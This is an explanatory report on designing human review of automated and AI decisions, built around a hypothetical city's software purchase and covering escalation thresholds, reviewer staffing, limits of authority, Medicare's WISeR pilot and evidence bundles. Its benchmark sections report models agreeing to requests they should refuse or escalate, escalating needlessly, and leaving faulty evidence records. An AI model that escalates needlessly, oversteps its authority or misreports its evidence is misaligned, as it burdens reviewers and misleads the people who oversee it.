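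Reviewers can use the same measure to choose cases when they have time for only some of them. When false alarms and misses were equally bad, using it to choose 10% of the X-rays for review raised the share of right decisions by 8.8 percentage points. The gain was 7.4 points when choosing the X-rays closest to the model's decision boundary, 4.6 when choosing those where the radiologist could add most to the prediction, and 3.9 when choosing at random. When false alarms were five times as bad as misses, no method helped much, even when the radiologist reviewed half the X-rays.

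The simpler method of choosing the closest cases gave most of the benefit, and a city could use it without predicting what its reviewers will say. Both methods depend on someone's estimates of the harm each kind of mistake does. If the city underestimates the harm of wrongly refusing a small supplier, the software will send few refusals to reviewers, and the suppliers who bear that harm will get the least human attention. Shah and colleagues recommend checking which groups get fewer reviews under such a system.

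### Queues and fixed budgets

The $40 review cost assumes that a reviewer is free. When other cases are waiting, each escalation also delays the cases behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds this delay to the formula. Its threshold is 1 − M/w, where M is the cost of the review plus the expected future cost of adding one more case to the queue. As the queue grows, M rises and the threshold falls, so the software decides more of the doubtful cases itself.

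In their model, if no new cases arrive, clearing a queue of b cases costs hb(b + 1)/(2μ), where h is the hourly cost of each waiting case and μ is the probability that the reviewer finishes a case in any given hour. Adding one more case raises that cost by h(b + 1)/μ. If each waiting invoice costs $2 an hour, the reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing one each hour and nine are already waiting, a tenth invoice adds 2 × 10/0.5 = $40. Including the cost of the review itself brings M to $80, which lowers the threshold from 0.96 to 0.92. This calculation leaves out the extra wait for invoices that arrive later.

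In the model, cases can't be escalated when the queue is full, so the software's answer stands. That may be acceptable for a question-answering service, but a city's doubtful payment should wait or go to another team. The model also assumes that experts always give the right answer. This could be less realistic when the queue is long, because experts may feel pressure to clear it and spend less time on each case.

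Saketos and colleagues also address the problem that a system learning the threshold gets feedback only when an expert finishes reviewing a case it escalated. If a few early results make the system look reliable at some confidence level, it may stop escalating those cases and never get the reviews that would show it was wrong. Their algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of its accuracy until it has enough reviews. The city could get the same information by having people check a small random sample of the invoices the software paid automatically.

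Other organisations fix the amount of review first and then decide how to spend it. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes such a system at the furniture retailer Wayfair, which checks whether a photograph meets the 11 business rules for a product's main image. The system can use a cheap model, a more expensive one that reasons first, or a person, with a target of sending about 20% of images to people. These are mainly images on which both models are likely to fail, since paying for more reasoning would not help there.

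In the test, people reviewed 21.7% of images, and overall accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 68.0% for the cheap model alone. The study counted every reviewed image as correct, so these figures imply that the system was right on about 78% of the images it handled without a person. Both models failed on 20.9% of images. The same amount of review could have caught all of those failures if the system had predicted them perfectly. In practice, about 17% of all images still got a wrong decision. A simpler system based on the models' stated confidence reached 82.0% accuracy with 20.0% of images reviewed, so the new router's main benefit was lower spending on reasoning.

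A fixed budget makes staffing predictable, but it doesn't show whether the next review would be worth its cost. If Lyu and colleagues' method sends the worst 20% of cases to people, the case just below the cut-off may have a 2% or a 30% chance of being wrong. The city can compare that case with the cost threshold. If the expected cost of an error in that case is far above the cost of a review, the city has too few reviewers. If it is far below, the reviewers could be doing other work.

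### From cases to hours

Suppose the city's software checks 10,000 invoices a month and escalates 15% of them. If each review takes 20 minutes, reviewers spend 500 hours a month on the 1,500 escalated invoices. At Canale's figure of 120 useful hours a month per full-time employee, the city needs a little over four reviewers. At $40 each, the reviews cost $60,000 a month.

Each extra percentage point in the escalation rate adds 33 hours of reviewer work. The reviewers would work 987 hours at the 29.6% rate that Claude Sonnet 5 needed in the hospital audits, and 1,307 hours at GPT-5.4's 39.2%.

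The number of checks matters too. If each invoice goes through 20 checks and each check independently escalates 1% of invoices, about 18% of invoices will reach a person. With 36 checks, the number of rules in the Austrian bank's study, the share rises to 30%. A team that tests each check separately may consider 1% negligible and underestimate the total.

The 20-minute average is probably the weakest assumption, because software tends to settle the easy cases and leave the hard ones, which took people longer even before the software arrived. Canale gives an example in which 20% of cases go to people, and those cases used to take twice as long as the average, so they accounted for 40% of the original hours. If each one now takes 50% longer, perhaps because the reviewer also has to check what the software did, they take up 60% of the original hours. The software then handles 80% of cases but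 saves at most 40% of the hours.

More formally, let q be the share of cases that the software escalates, T the time that a case took before automation and e(T) the chance of escalating a case that took that long. The escalated cases' share of the original work is

q + Cov(T, e(T)) / (average T).

If longer cases are more likely to be escalated, the covariance is positive, and escalated cases make up a larger share of the work than of the number of cases. An organisation with records of how long past cases took can calculate their share of the work before it buys anything, by applying the proposed routing rule to those cases and adding up the hours.

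The remaining hours also include ordinary reviews, such as signatures and sampled audits, as well as correcting mistakes and maintaining the system. Canale uses the example of an invented organisation with 140 full-time reviewers in nine groups. In every scenario, the software escalates the same 23% of cases, which accounted for 47% of the original work.

| Time per escalated case, compared with before | Ordinary review per case, as a share of the original average | Extra correction per case | Monthly support per group | Full-time staff needed |
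|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10% | None | None | 44 |
| The same | 10% | None | 120 hours | 85 |
| The same | 10% | 30 minutes | 120 hours | 89 |
| Half as long again | 35% | 2 hours | 240 hours | 169 |

In the last scenario, the organisation needs more people than it had before automation, even though the software handles 77% of cases without escalating them. Canale chose the inputs, so these scenarios are illustrations rather than measurements. But they show that a supplier's claim to automate 77% of cases is little help in estimating staffing unless the supplier also states how long the other 23% take.

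Low volume can have the same effect. In another of Canale's examples, a team reviews only five projects of one type each month. The work used to take 120 hours a month but takes 174 with the software, because maintaining the system for that type of project takes 66 hours a month regardless of how many projects arrive. At 95 projects a month, using the software would take 7% less work than before. The city may therefore be better off automating its invoice checks and leaving a rare kind of contract entirely to its lawyers.

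Shortening reviews can save as much reviewer time as escalating fewer cases. If the city's 1,500 escalated invoices took 40 minutes each instead of 20, reviewers would need 1,000 hours a month. Cutting each review back to 20 minutes would save 500 of those hours, the same as halving the escalation rate, without leaving more doubtful cases for the software to decide alone.

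## Who may decide: limits on the system and on the reviewer

The city's software has no authority to grant an exception for the price of the records system, however certain the facts are, so the cost calculation for invoices does not help there. Uncertainty and lack of authority are separate reasons to escalate. Better evidence or a better model can reduce uncertainty, but only the policy owner can give the software more authority.

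### Certain of the answer, but not entitled to act

Bandara and colleagues tested a $45,000 supermarket order from a supplier on the company's verified list. Nobody doubted the amount, but the agent still had to stop because the order exceeded $10,000 and a purchase order is hard to undo. Their framework escalates an action if a rule prohibits it, if it is irreversible, or if the agent is unsure whether the rules allow it. An agent with perfect judgement would still have to escalate for the first two reasons.

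An agent's authority can also shrink while its task stays the same. In another scenario, a disruption among suppliers activated a temporary rule that sent every change of supplier to a manager, whatever the value. The agent could normally have switched to another verified supplier on its own, but it correctly escalated in all ten runs. Across the study's 40 runs, it made the right decision 38 times. It never escalated needlessly, though the runs that required no escalation covered only two situations.

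One of the company's rules requires a person to confirm every purchase order. Taken literally, this includes a $200 order, so the agent must stop whether an order is above or below the $10,000 limit. The limit matters only if it changes who must act. For example, any buyer might confirm a small order, while only a manager may approve a large one. A rule that requires only "human approval" doesn't specify who may give it.

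### How well models recognise the limits of their role

Sheshanarayana and Magar designed DiscernBench to test whether models recognise these limits. A model should escalate when a decision belongs to somebody else, as with a request that would bypass a required approval. If its role includes the authority to refuse, it should refuse a bad request directly.

In one scenario, based on a Canadian transport safety report, a chief pilot assigns a night passenger flight to a company pilot who has not completed the required night training on that type of aircraft. The right answer is for the company pilot to refuse, because they know about the gap and have the standing to turn the flight down. Escalation would give someone else a decision that the company pilot can already make.

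Each scenario comes in four versions: a neutral request, an urgent one, one that invokes the requester's rank, and one that appeals to team spirit. The table gives the results for models that answered without advice from specialist agents.

| Who decided | Right decisions | Needless escalations, as a share of cases that should not be escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human annotators | 96.0% | 0.5% |
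| Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model | 73.2% | 7.2% |
| Average of eight models | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.8% | 0.0% |

Qwen 2.5 7B never escalated needlessly, but it should have refused or escalated about 59% of the requests it agreed to. A model can therefore have a low rate of needless escalation because it agrees to almost anything. The eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The test also leaves out options that a real official has, such as asking a question or approving with conditions.

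The wording of a request also affected the models' decisions. On average, they gave the same decision on all four versions of a scenario 83.9% of the time. When three specialist agents advised a final one, this fell to 72.6%. Writing "urgent" on a purchase should not expand what the software is authorized to decide.

The specialist design also shows how needless escalations build up. When the specialists disagreed, Mistral Small followed a lone recommendation to escalate 69.8% of the time, but a lone recommendation to comply only 0.2% of the time. When Sheshanarayana and Magar removed the agent that checked only whether oversight was needed, Phi-4's rate of needless escalation fell from 41.9% to 22.7%. A city that adds an agent only to check whether a person needs to review a decision should expect it to recommend review too often.

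### Declaring the reason for an escalation

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording work that people and software agents share. An agent that should not decide a case declares an abstention and gives a category, such as insufficient evidence, policy conflict or authority boundary. These three categories fit the city's missing certificate, contradictory clauses and price breach, respectively. A coordinating program records the abstention and escalates the case to the appropriate person or group.

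CHAP separates declared abstentions from timeouts, crashes and low-confidence answers, which makes the abstention totals useful. If most abstentions are for insufficient evidence, the city may need better connections to registers. If most occur at an authority boundary and reviewers approve nearly all of those cases, the software's limit may be too low.

An agent can still choose the wrong category and send a case to the wrong desk. The city could reduce this risk by having a rule engine declare the authority boundary and letting a language model propose the other categories. CHAP is still a draft. Two versions of its software pass the same technical tests, but Shahid and colleagues say CHAP needs pilots and comparative studies. Nobody yet knows whether declared reasons lead to faster or better reviews.

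### A routing table for the city's purchase

The full routing table for the records system gives every reviewer a deadline and adds a substitute for one who has to step aside.

| Trigger | Recipient | Permitted outcomes | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price above $150,000 without competition | Procurement director | Grant a written exception, order a competition or refuse | 5 working days | The case moves to a named deputy, then to the city manager; the purchase waits |
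| No valid certificate after two requests to the supplier | Security officer | Accept other proof, accept the gap on conditions or refuse | 5 working days | The case moves to a named deputy, and the department gets a notice; the purchase waits |
| Contract and annex conflict on backups | Contracts lawyer | Rule on which clause governs this purchase, or require an amendment | 10 working days | The case moves to the head of the legal office; the purchase waits |
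| A reviewer has an interest in the supplier | That reviewer's named substitute | The same as for the original reviewer | The original deadline starts again | The case moves to the next person on the list; the purchase waits |

The purchase can go ahead only when all three problems are settled. A price exception from the procurement director does not excuse the missing certificate, even if the director is senior to the security officer. The software should therefore record each approval against one rule rather than the whole purchase.

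If each of the three reviewers uses the full time, the purchase waits 20 working days when they work one after another and ten when they work at the same time. But working at the same time may waste the lawyer's work if the director refuses the purchase on the second day. Settling the price first makes sense when the lawyer is busy and the department can wait.

### Why silence should not count as approval

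If the director's silence counted as approval, the purchase would go through just as it would have without escalation, only five days later. The director may be ill, overloaded or unaware of the request, so the city could not infer anything about the purchase from the silence. The software would in effect have the power that the city withheld from it. The rule would also help people avoid scrutiny, since a request sent just before a holiday would be most likely to get through.

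New York's rule that a contract may go ahead 30 days after filing is easier to defend. An agency with the power to make contracts has already chosen to make this one, and the comptroller has only limited grounds for stopping it. If the comptroller doesn't respond, the agency's decision stands. In the hypothetical city, by contrast, nobody with the power to grant an exception has decided anything yet.

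CHAP also allows a default answer for narrow questions that an agent asks during a task. The question has fixed options, and one applies if nobody answers in time. This is reasonable when the agent could have chosen the default without asking. It would be a mistake to use it for an exception to the competition rule.

Silence should not count as refusal either, because the supplier would lose the sale without anyone having made a decision or given a reason. The software should record the purchase as undecided and keep forwarding it to people who can decide. The last person in line has to be someone whose job includes finding out why the others did not answer.

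Waiting for a decision can also cost money. If the department pays $300 a day to keep its old records system running, a wait of ten working days would cost $3,000, and the supplier's quotation might expire in the meantime. Each escalated case should show this cost and the quotation's expiry date, so that a deputy with six cases can see which one to open first. When delay would be dangerous, the city needs a faster route to a decision or a temporary measure that it has approved in advance, such as a one-month extension of the old system's contract.

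### Limits on the reviewer

A reviewer's decision can exceed the reviewer's own authority. In an example from Shahid and colleagues, a support agent proposes a customer credit above its limit. A human reviewer changes the amount, but the new figure exceeds a second limit, so the case also goes to another reviewer. The software must therefore check both the agent's proposal and the reviewer's decision. If the city's director may grant exceptions up to $250,000 and adds $75,000 of staff training to the records system, a more senior person must approve the new total of $255,000. The software should also add up related orders, because two purchases of $140,000 from the same supplier may be one purchase split to stay below the limit.

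Separation of duties means that one person should not control a transaction from start to finish. The official who requested the records system should not approve the exception for it, and whoever approves the exception should not also confirm delivery and release the payment. The software should compare people and not only job titles, because a deputy standing in for the director may be the person who requested the system.

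A reviewer whose spouse works for the supplier has to step aside, however small the purchase. Software can compare a supplier's name with the interests that staff have declared, but this check will not find undeclared interests. Under CHAP, a human reviewer can abstain as well as approve or reject, so stepping aside leaves a record and does not look like a missed deadline.

Some rules cannot be waived by anyone at the reviewer's level. The director can grant an exception to the $150,000 limit if it is the city's own policy and the policy allows exceptions. If a state law sets the limit, only the exceptions in that law apply. In the framework of Bandara and colleagues, company-wide rules prevail over more specific ones, yet an agent still escalates an action that a company-wide rule prohibits. Escalating is useful only if someone can lift the prohibition or correct a factual mistake. Otherwise,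 a manager may be led to approve an action they have no power to approve. The city's software could instead return the file with the reason, as long as the department can dispute the facts with a person.

An exception also needs a reason that addresses the rule's purpose. Competition is meant to get the city a fair price and give suppliers an equal chance. "The department needs the system soon" addresses neither aim. A better reason would be that only this supplier's software can read the city's existing archive, and that two other cities paid a similar price. Bandara and colleagues store each rule with its rationale, such as the financial risk of large orders, to help agents apply the rule in new situations. They didn't compare rules with and without a rationale, but a reviewer judging an exception would need to know the rationale. The exception should also name the purchase, the maximum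 amount and an expiry date, so nobody can reuse it for next year's renewal.

### When software may approve but only a person may refuse

An organisation can also let software approve routine requests but require a person to make every refusal. The usual argument for this asymmetric authority is that a wrong refusal falls on one applicant, who may be ill or poor and unable to contest it, while the organisation can usually absorb a wrong approval.

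California has a law of this kind for health coverage, Senate Bill 1120. It covers health plans and disability insurers, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. The governor signed it in September 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. Its central rule, quoted in Proskauer (2024), is that AI tools may not "deny, delay or modify" care based even in part on medical necessity. DLA Piper (2024) adds that decisions must use the patient's own medical information and cannot rest solely on group data. Licensed professionals already made these decisions, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, so the main change was probably to clarify that software cannot replace them.

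On a strict reading, the California rule limits automated approvals as well as denials. It reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, and an approval can depend on such a determination just as a refusal does. Software could therefore approve only requests that raise no question of necessity. The ban on delay could also apply where the ban on denial does not, for example to software that leaves a doubtful request in a queue for weeks.

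Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people over 65, is testing a clearer version. Its WISeR pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. For certain procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine, doctors can request approval beforehand or have the claim reviewed before payment. Private contractors do the reviews with AI and clinical staff. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires a clinician to review a request before the contractor refuses it, but not before the contractor approves it. HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, reports that one contractor, Humata, says its software never denies requests itself and flags those it cannot clear so that clinicians can review them.

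Approvals under WISeR are provisional and last 120 days. A refusal must come with a detailed explanation, and the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. A contractor can dismiss a request without medical review if basic information is missing, such as a valid Medicare number. This is sensible for a mistyped number, but it also means that a patient can go without an approval that no clinician has refused.

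### What happened under WISeR

The clinician requirement did not prevent long delays. Contractors should normally answer within three days, or two for urgent cases. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters when CMS wrote to it in late February. CMS also complained of blank or incomplete letters in Washington and questioned denial patterns there.

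The New Jersey contractor took responsibility and reported that it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona contractor blamed a compressed start and technical faults, which it said had not affected clinical reviews. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. But in an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, patients were waiting four to eight weeks just for approval of procedures they used to receive within about two weeks, and a rule about who may refuse a request gives little protection against such delays.

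A lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, brought out more records. Cohen (2026) writes for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that about 1,000 pages show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, reports 5,944 denials in the records and a wait of 83 days. These figures show that the problems affected more than a handful of patients, but they do not show how many denials were wrong, and the longest waits may be far from typical.

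The reviewers also work for companies with a stake in the result. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, contractors can earn a share of the savings from requests they refuse. CMS tries to counter this incentive with audits and lower pay for inaccurate or late decisions. It also withholds or recovers the payment if an appeal overturns the refusal, and it pays only once per patient for each service, so repeated refusals earn nothing extra. These safeguards help, but the contractor may still keep the payment if a patient gives up after a wrong refusal. A city would not let a procurement officer earn a commission on each rejected supplier, and the same caution should apply when a contractor employs the reviewer.

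WISeR also raised questions about whether CMS could introduce such a system by itself. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the notice launching the pilot substantially affected the rights of doctors and patients, so CMS should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. The pilot was still running in November.

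### The harm done by unchecked approvals

Critics of asymmetric authority object that wrong approvals also do harm, and that a rule aimed at refusals makes wrong approvals easy to overlook. An unnecessary spinal procedure exposes a patient to risk and costs the public money. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, opposes WISeR but sets out its rationale, that paying doctors for each service gives them a reason to order too many. Health economists writing for the USC Schaeffer Center believe the pilot could save Medicare money.

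Some evidence suggests that the reviews changed what doctors did. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett's study of the pilot's first six months. Compared with other states, spinal steroid injections in the pilot states fell by about 15% and other targeted procedures by about 20%. Procedures outside the pilot did not change significantly, so a general decline in treatment is an unlikely explanation.

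The fall does not show that the reviewers made good decisions. The targeted procedures are generally of low value, but Levin-Scherz notes that some patients might benefit from them. Doctors may have stopped requesting some procedures because of the paperwork, in which case neither the software nor a clinician judged whether those patients needed them. The data included people outside Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

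The best reply to the objection is that, under asymmetric authority, software can limit its approvals to requests that clearly meet every condition and send the rest to a person. The organisation can also have people check a random sample of approvals, and it can make approvals provisional, as WISeR does. These measures cost money, and the sample has to be large enough to find errors that nobody complains about.

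Checking a sample of automated decisions afterwards works less well when an approval is hard to reverse. When a city buys a records system, residents' data could leak before anyone checks the decision, so the software should be able to pause the purchase but not approve an exception. For housing support claims, the software should be able to approve a claim but not refuse one, because a mistaken payment costs the city some money, while a mistaken refusal could leave a resident without a home.

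## What an evidence bundle must contain

If the supplier has not produced its certificate after two requests, the city's security officer gets five working days to decide what happens next. The officer has other cases and has never seen this one, so the decision depends heavily on the evidence bundle.

The contents of an evidence bundle depend on the question the reviewer has to answer. In the certificate case, the question is whether the city may sign even though the supplier has not shown that it holds a certificate. The bundle is good enough if, with only the bundle and its linked sources, the officer can answer that question, defend the answer a year later and notice any mistake the software made. Designers easily forget the last requirement, because a bundle without doubtful material looks tidier and more convincing.

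### The bundle for the missing certificate

The dates and documents below are as hypothetical as the purchase.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision sought | May the city sign for the hosted records system although the supplier has not shown a current security certificate? |
| Rule | Information Security Policy, version 4.2, section 7.3, in force since 1 January 2026: "A supplier that hosts residents' data must hold a current security certificate for the hosted service." |
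| Facts | The system would hold residents' data (draft main contract, schedule 1, page 3, 1 September 2026). The issuer's register lists a certificate for this service that expired on 31 March 2026 (entry viewed 24 September 2026, copy attached). None of the 14 documents in the file is a later certificate; the software could read all 14. |
| Verdicts | Certificate: inconclusive. Liability insurance: satisfied. Price: failed, now with the procurement director. Data location: conflict, now with the contracts lawyer. |
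| Why the software stopped | Insufficient evidence. The supplier may have renewed the certificate, and only the security officer may accept other proof or a gap. |
| Steps already tried | 8 September: searched the register by company number and service name. 9 September: first request. 15 September: the supplier sent a letter but no certificate. 16 September: second request, with delivery receipt. 23 September: deadline passed. 24 September: repeated the register search, with the same result. |
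| Contrary evidence | The supplier's letter mentions a successful renewal audit in August, which suggests that a new certificate may exist. The letter names no auditor. |
| Options and consequences | Accept other proof, such as the auditor's report: this problem is settled, but residents' data is at risk if the proof is poor. Accept the gap for 60 days, with no residents' records on the system until a certificate arrives: the city can sign, but someone must track the condition. Refuse: the department keeps its old system at $300 a day and looks for another supplier. The quotation expires on 30 October. |
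| Mandate and deadline | The security officer may choose any of these options for this purchase, but may not decide the price or data-location problems. The decision is due on 1 October 2026. After that, the case moves to the named deputy, and the purchase waits. |

The bundle must open with a question that has a few possible answers, because a request to "review this supplier's security" could keep the officer busy for days. It must quote the exact policy clause, since the verdict depends on whether the supplier must hold a certificate or the file must contain one. It must also give the policy's version number, which protects the officer if the policy has changed by the time an auditor reads the decision.

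Each fact has a location so that the officer can open the right page in seconds, and a date because the register could change. The verdicts on the other rules show that accepting the gap would not by itself release the purchase. They also help the officer avoid spending time on a purchase that the procurement director may be about to refuse.

The reason for stopping affects what the officer does first. If a register was offline, the officer would only need to try it again. The list of steps already taken keeps the officer from sending the supplier a third identical email, and it should include the exact search terms. BCLP's *New OFSI decision gives best guidance yet on sanctions due diligence* describes a UK bank that processed 24 payments, worth £77,383.39 in total, for a sanctioned customer. The customer's passport used a common variant spelling of the name, and the bank's screening system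 missed it. The UK sanctions office fined the bank £160,000. A reviewer could have spotted that weakness from a list of the spellings searched, but not from "No match found".

The bundle includes the supplier's letter because an officer who never saw it might refuse a supplier that had just passed its audit. Similarly, *AS 1105*, the audit-evidence standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, defines evidence to include both information that supports management's claims and information that contradicts them.

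### Bundles for other decisions

Since 2020, the US Army has used something similar for a narrower question, whether a prospective contractor is "responsible", meaning able and eligible to perform a federal contract. The U.S. Army's *5109.103 Policy* requires contracting officials to use a program called DORA to help them decide. According to Route Fifty's 2020 article *How the Army's DORA bot cuts manual work for contracting professionals*, an official emails the vendor's identification number to DORA, which searches two federal registers and returns a summary with screenshots. It also fills in a standard memo, ticking boxes and flagging problems such as an exclusion or a tax deficiency. The Federal Acquisition Institute's *Determination of Responsibility Assistant (DORA) Bot* reports about 8,000 users.

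The Army says that DORA does in five minutes what used to take an hour, but a contracting officer still makes the determination. The saving comes from collecting and filing evidence, which is a good reason to automate that part first. The city could usefully adopt DORA's practice of saving screenshots, because they preserve what a register displayed on the day of the decision. The memo is less informative about what nobody checked. An unflagged vendor has no recorded problem in those two registers, but responsibility also includes whether the vendor has the money and equipment for the work. Other agencies interested in DORA wanted it to search more sites.

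Evidence bundles for financial documents need finer detail, because one misread symbol can make a payment look like money received. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proposes a packet for each value that software extracts. Each packet contains the value, the exact text on the page, its location, any rule used to convert it, its row and column, the software's confidence and the results of consistency checks. In one example, a statement shows a payroll payment as "(480,000.00)", with parentheses marking money going out. If the software reports a positive amount, the reviewer can see whether it misread the characters, misinterpreted the parentheses or linked the figure to the wrong column.

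The city would also benefit from storing the exact text separately from its interpretation. A certificate that expires on "04/03/2027" is valid until 4 March or 3 April, depending on which date format the issuer uses. A bundle with only "3 April 2027" would not show the reviewer that the date format was a guess.

Lonkar also recommends recording the reviewer's action, time and reason. The organisation can then separate the errors that reviewers corrected from those they accepted, and count the correct answers they changed. The paper sets out a method but reports no tests of it, so it doesn't show how much the extra detail helps.

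In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), each escalation identifies the person who owns the decision, the outcome at stake, the supporting evidence, the options, a recommended action and the reason the software cannot decide. It also records what is on hold and what will release it, because the facts may change before an approval arrives. If the supplier switched to another data centre while the officer was deciding, an approval based on the old bundle should not release the purchase. Jarmak uses a similar format to manage a group of coding agents, but has not measured its effect on reviewers' time or on the errors they miss. The city's bundle leaves out the recommended action because a recommendation can change how accurately people decide.

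Sanctions screening shows why a bundle needs to include differences as well as similarities. Banks and other companies compare customers' names with official lists, and many of the resulting alerts are false. OFAC's *FAQ 5*, which the US Treasury's sanctions office rewrote in September 2026, recommends these steps:

1. Find out which list or sanctions programme produced the alert.
2. Establish whether the alert concerns a listed name, a country or some other target.
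3. Compare the full list entry with everything known about the customer.
4. If the match seems valid, look for a licence or exemption that permits the transaction.
5. If there is none, determine whether the law requires freezing the property or rejecting the transaction.
6. Report either action within ten business days, and keep records of the investigation.

In the third step, a different date of birth or nationality counts against a match. A shared address may mean little, because several businesses can use the same one. If a bundle listed only the matching name and city, too many alerts would look valid.

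The records also matter more than they used to. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) generally recommended discussing a match with OFAC before blocking a transaction, unless the match was exact. The 2026 guidance states that OFAC does not confirm matches. A company now has to judge matches itself, so it needs a record of the information behind each decision.

| Field | DORA | Lonkar | Jarmak | OFAC |
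|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision sought | Is the vendor responsible? | Is the extracted value right? | A question the reviewer can answer in one line | Is the match valid, and what must the company do? |
| Facts and sources | Register results and screenshots | Exact text and its place on the page | Evidence for the flag | The list entry and the customer's details |
| Reason for concern | A flag, such as an exclusion | Low confidence or a failed consistency check | Why the software cannot decide | The screening alert |
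| Contrary evidence | No separate field | Consistency checks | No separate field | Details that do not match |
| Options | Responsible or not responsible | Confirm, correct or escalate | Listed, with a recommendation | Block, reject or proceed |

### Evidence and explanation

A language model could add a fluent paragraph to any of these bundles, such as "The supplier follows good security practice and is probably renewing its certificate." The officer could agree or disagree, but could not test the claim. Jarmak distinguishes this kind of explanation, which describes why an output might be right, from evidence that gives the reviewer a practical way to discover that the output is wrong.

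Suppose a coding agent changes how a program retries failed requests and explains that the new delays prevent overload. Jarmak would have the reviewer see the maximum number of attempts, the errors that trigger a retry, and a test that takes the program through failure and recovery. The reviewer can then check whether the program ever stops retrying.

For the city's backups, the equivalent evidence is the log of a trial restoration, showing the date, what the supplier restored and how long it took. The log has limits too, since restoring ten files does not prove that the supplier can restore the whole system. But the officer can see those limits in the log, while a paragraph praising the "robust" backups would hide them.

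The software's explanation can still help the officer find the right page of the log. The bundle should label it as software-generated and keep it out of the facts field. Otherwise, a later reader may mistake it for something the city established about the supplier.

### Enough evidence, and of the right kind

Auditors must obtain evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, meaning that it is relevant and reliable. How much they need depends on the risk of error and the quality of the evidence.

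This test works well for the missing certificate. The supplier's brochure, website and letter may all describe the service as certified, but they provide little independent confirmation because all three come from the supplier. A current entry for the service in the issuer's register would be stronger evidence than all three together.

How strong the evidence must be also depends on the option the officer is considering. The August letter is too weak to justify putting residents' records on the system, but it may justify signing on condition that no records are added until the certificate arrives, because that condition limits the harm if the letter is wrong. The officer should therefore judge the evidence separately for each option, which is another reason to include the options in the bundle.

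A supplier that sends a certificate as a PDF could have edited it after the issuer wrote it. Auditors face the same risk when a company gives them an electronic copy of a document such as a bank statement. PCAOB's *Release No. 2025-004* (2025) explains a new requirement for such documents, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, maintained and processed it. The auditor must also test either the information or the relevant controls, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Policy Statement on Evaluating Reliability of External Electronic Information* (2025).

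These rules do not bind the city, but its software can follow the same principle by comparing the supplier's PDF with the issuer's register. The bundle should show where each copy came from and whether the two agreed.

### Provenance and support

The provenance of a piece of evidence is its source, date, and version. Support is whether the evidence establishes the claim it accompanies. Evidence can have good provenance without supporting the claim, as the first row of this table shows.

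| Evidence that the records system has a current certificate | Provenance | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A register entry valid until 2027 for the supplier's payroll product | Good | None, because it covers another product |
| A register entry for the records system that expired in March 2026 | Good | Weak, because it shows only past certification |
| A PDF from the supplier for the records system, valid until 2027 but absent from the register | Doubtful | Strong if the PDF is genuine |
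| A register entry for the records system, valid until 2027 | Good | Strong |

Canale tested three language models on synthetic projects and measured how often they reached the right decision but left a faulty record. The benchmark, DGF-Bench, sends each of 300 projects through five or six reviews, such as procurement, legal and security. To pass a review, a model had to make the right decision, list exactly the right problems and actions, and stay within its mandate. It also had to cite sources it had opened and quote them exactly.

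| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek v4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews scored | 1,694 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Right decision | 1,694 (100%) | 1,668 (98.1%) | 1,619 (95.2%) |
| Passed in full | 1,609 (95.0%) | 1,416 (83.3%) | 1,261 (74.2%) |
| Failed only on evidence | 85 | 221 | 338 |
| Projects that passed every review | 230 of 299 | 127 of 300 | 74 of 300 |

In 644 reviews, the models therefore got everything right except the evidence. Some of these failures were trivial. In one project, Gemini correctly sent back a design that responded too slowly and lacked a required component, but it quoted two fields in the wrong order. Canale rescored the reviews, accepting reordered fields and different ways of writing the same number. This removed 69 of Gemini's 85 evidence-only failures, but only 38 of Luna's 221 and 52 of DeepSeek's 338.

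The procurement reviews show that a model can fail on evidence without inventing a source. DeepSeek made the right decision in 97% of them and Luna in 96%, but only 43% of DeepSeek's reviews and 33% of Luna's passed in full. In the 127 procurement reviews that failed on evidence, all 205 citations referred to sources the models had read. Some quotations omitted the deciding field, and others combined values from different records. The benchmark also rejected 26 of DeepSeek's citations because they pointed to spreadsheet files, although 25 of them quoted a row exactly.

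Combining values from different records could do harm in the city's purchase. Suppose the software quotes the service name from the expired certificate and the expiry date from the payroll product's certificate. Both quotations are genuine, but together they describe a certificate that does not exist. A program that only checked whether each quotation appeared in a source would accept them.

Canale proposes that a separate program copy each value, along with its source version, location and time of reading, so the model never has to retype it. This would prevent copying errors, but a person or program would still have to check whether the value answers the question. The city could help by breaking each rule into the points that need proof. For section 7.3, one certificate must both name the hosted service and be valid on the day of signing. If the bundle has a line for each point and both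 lines must cite the same certificate, a mismatch is easy to see.

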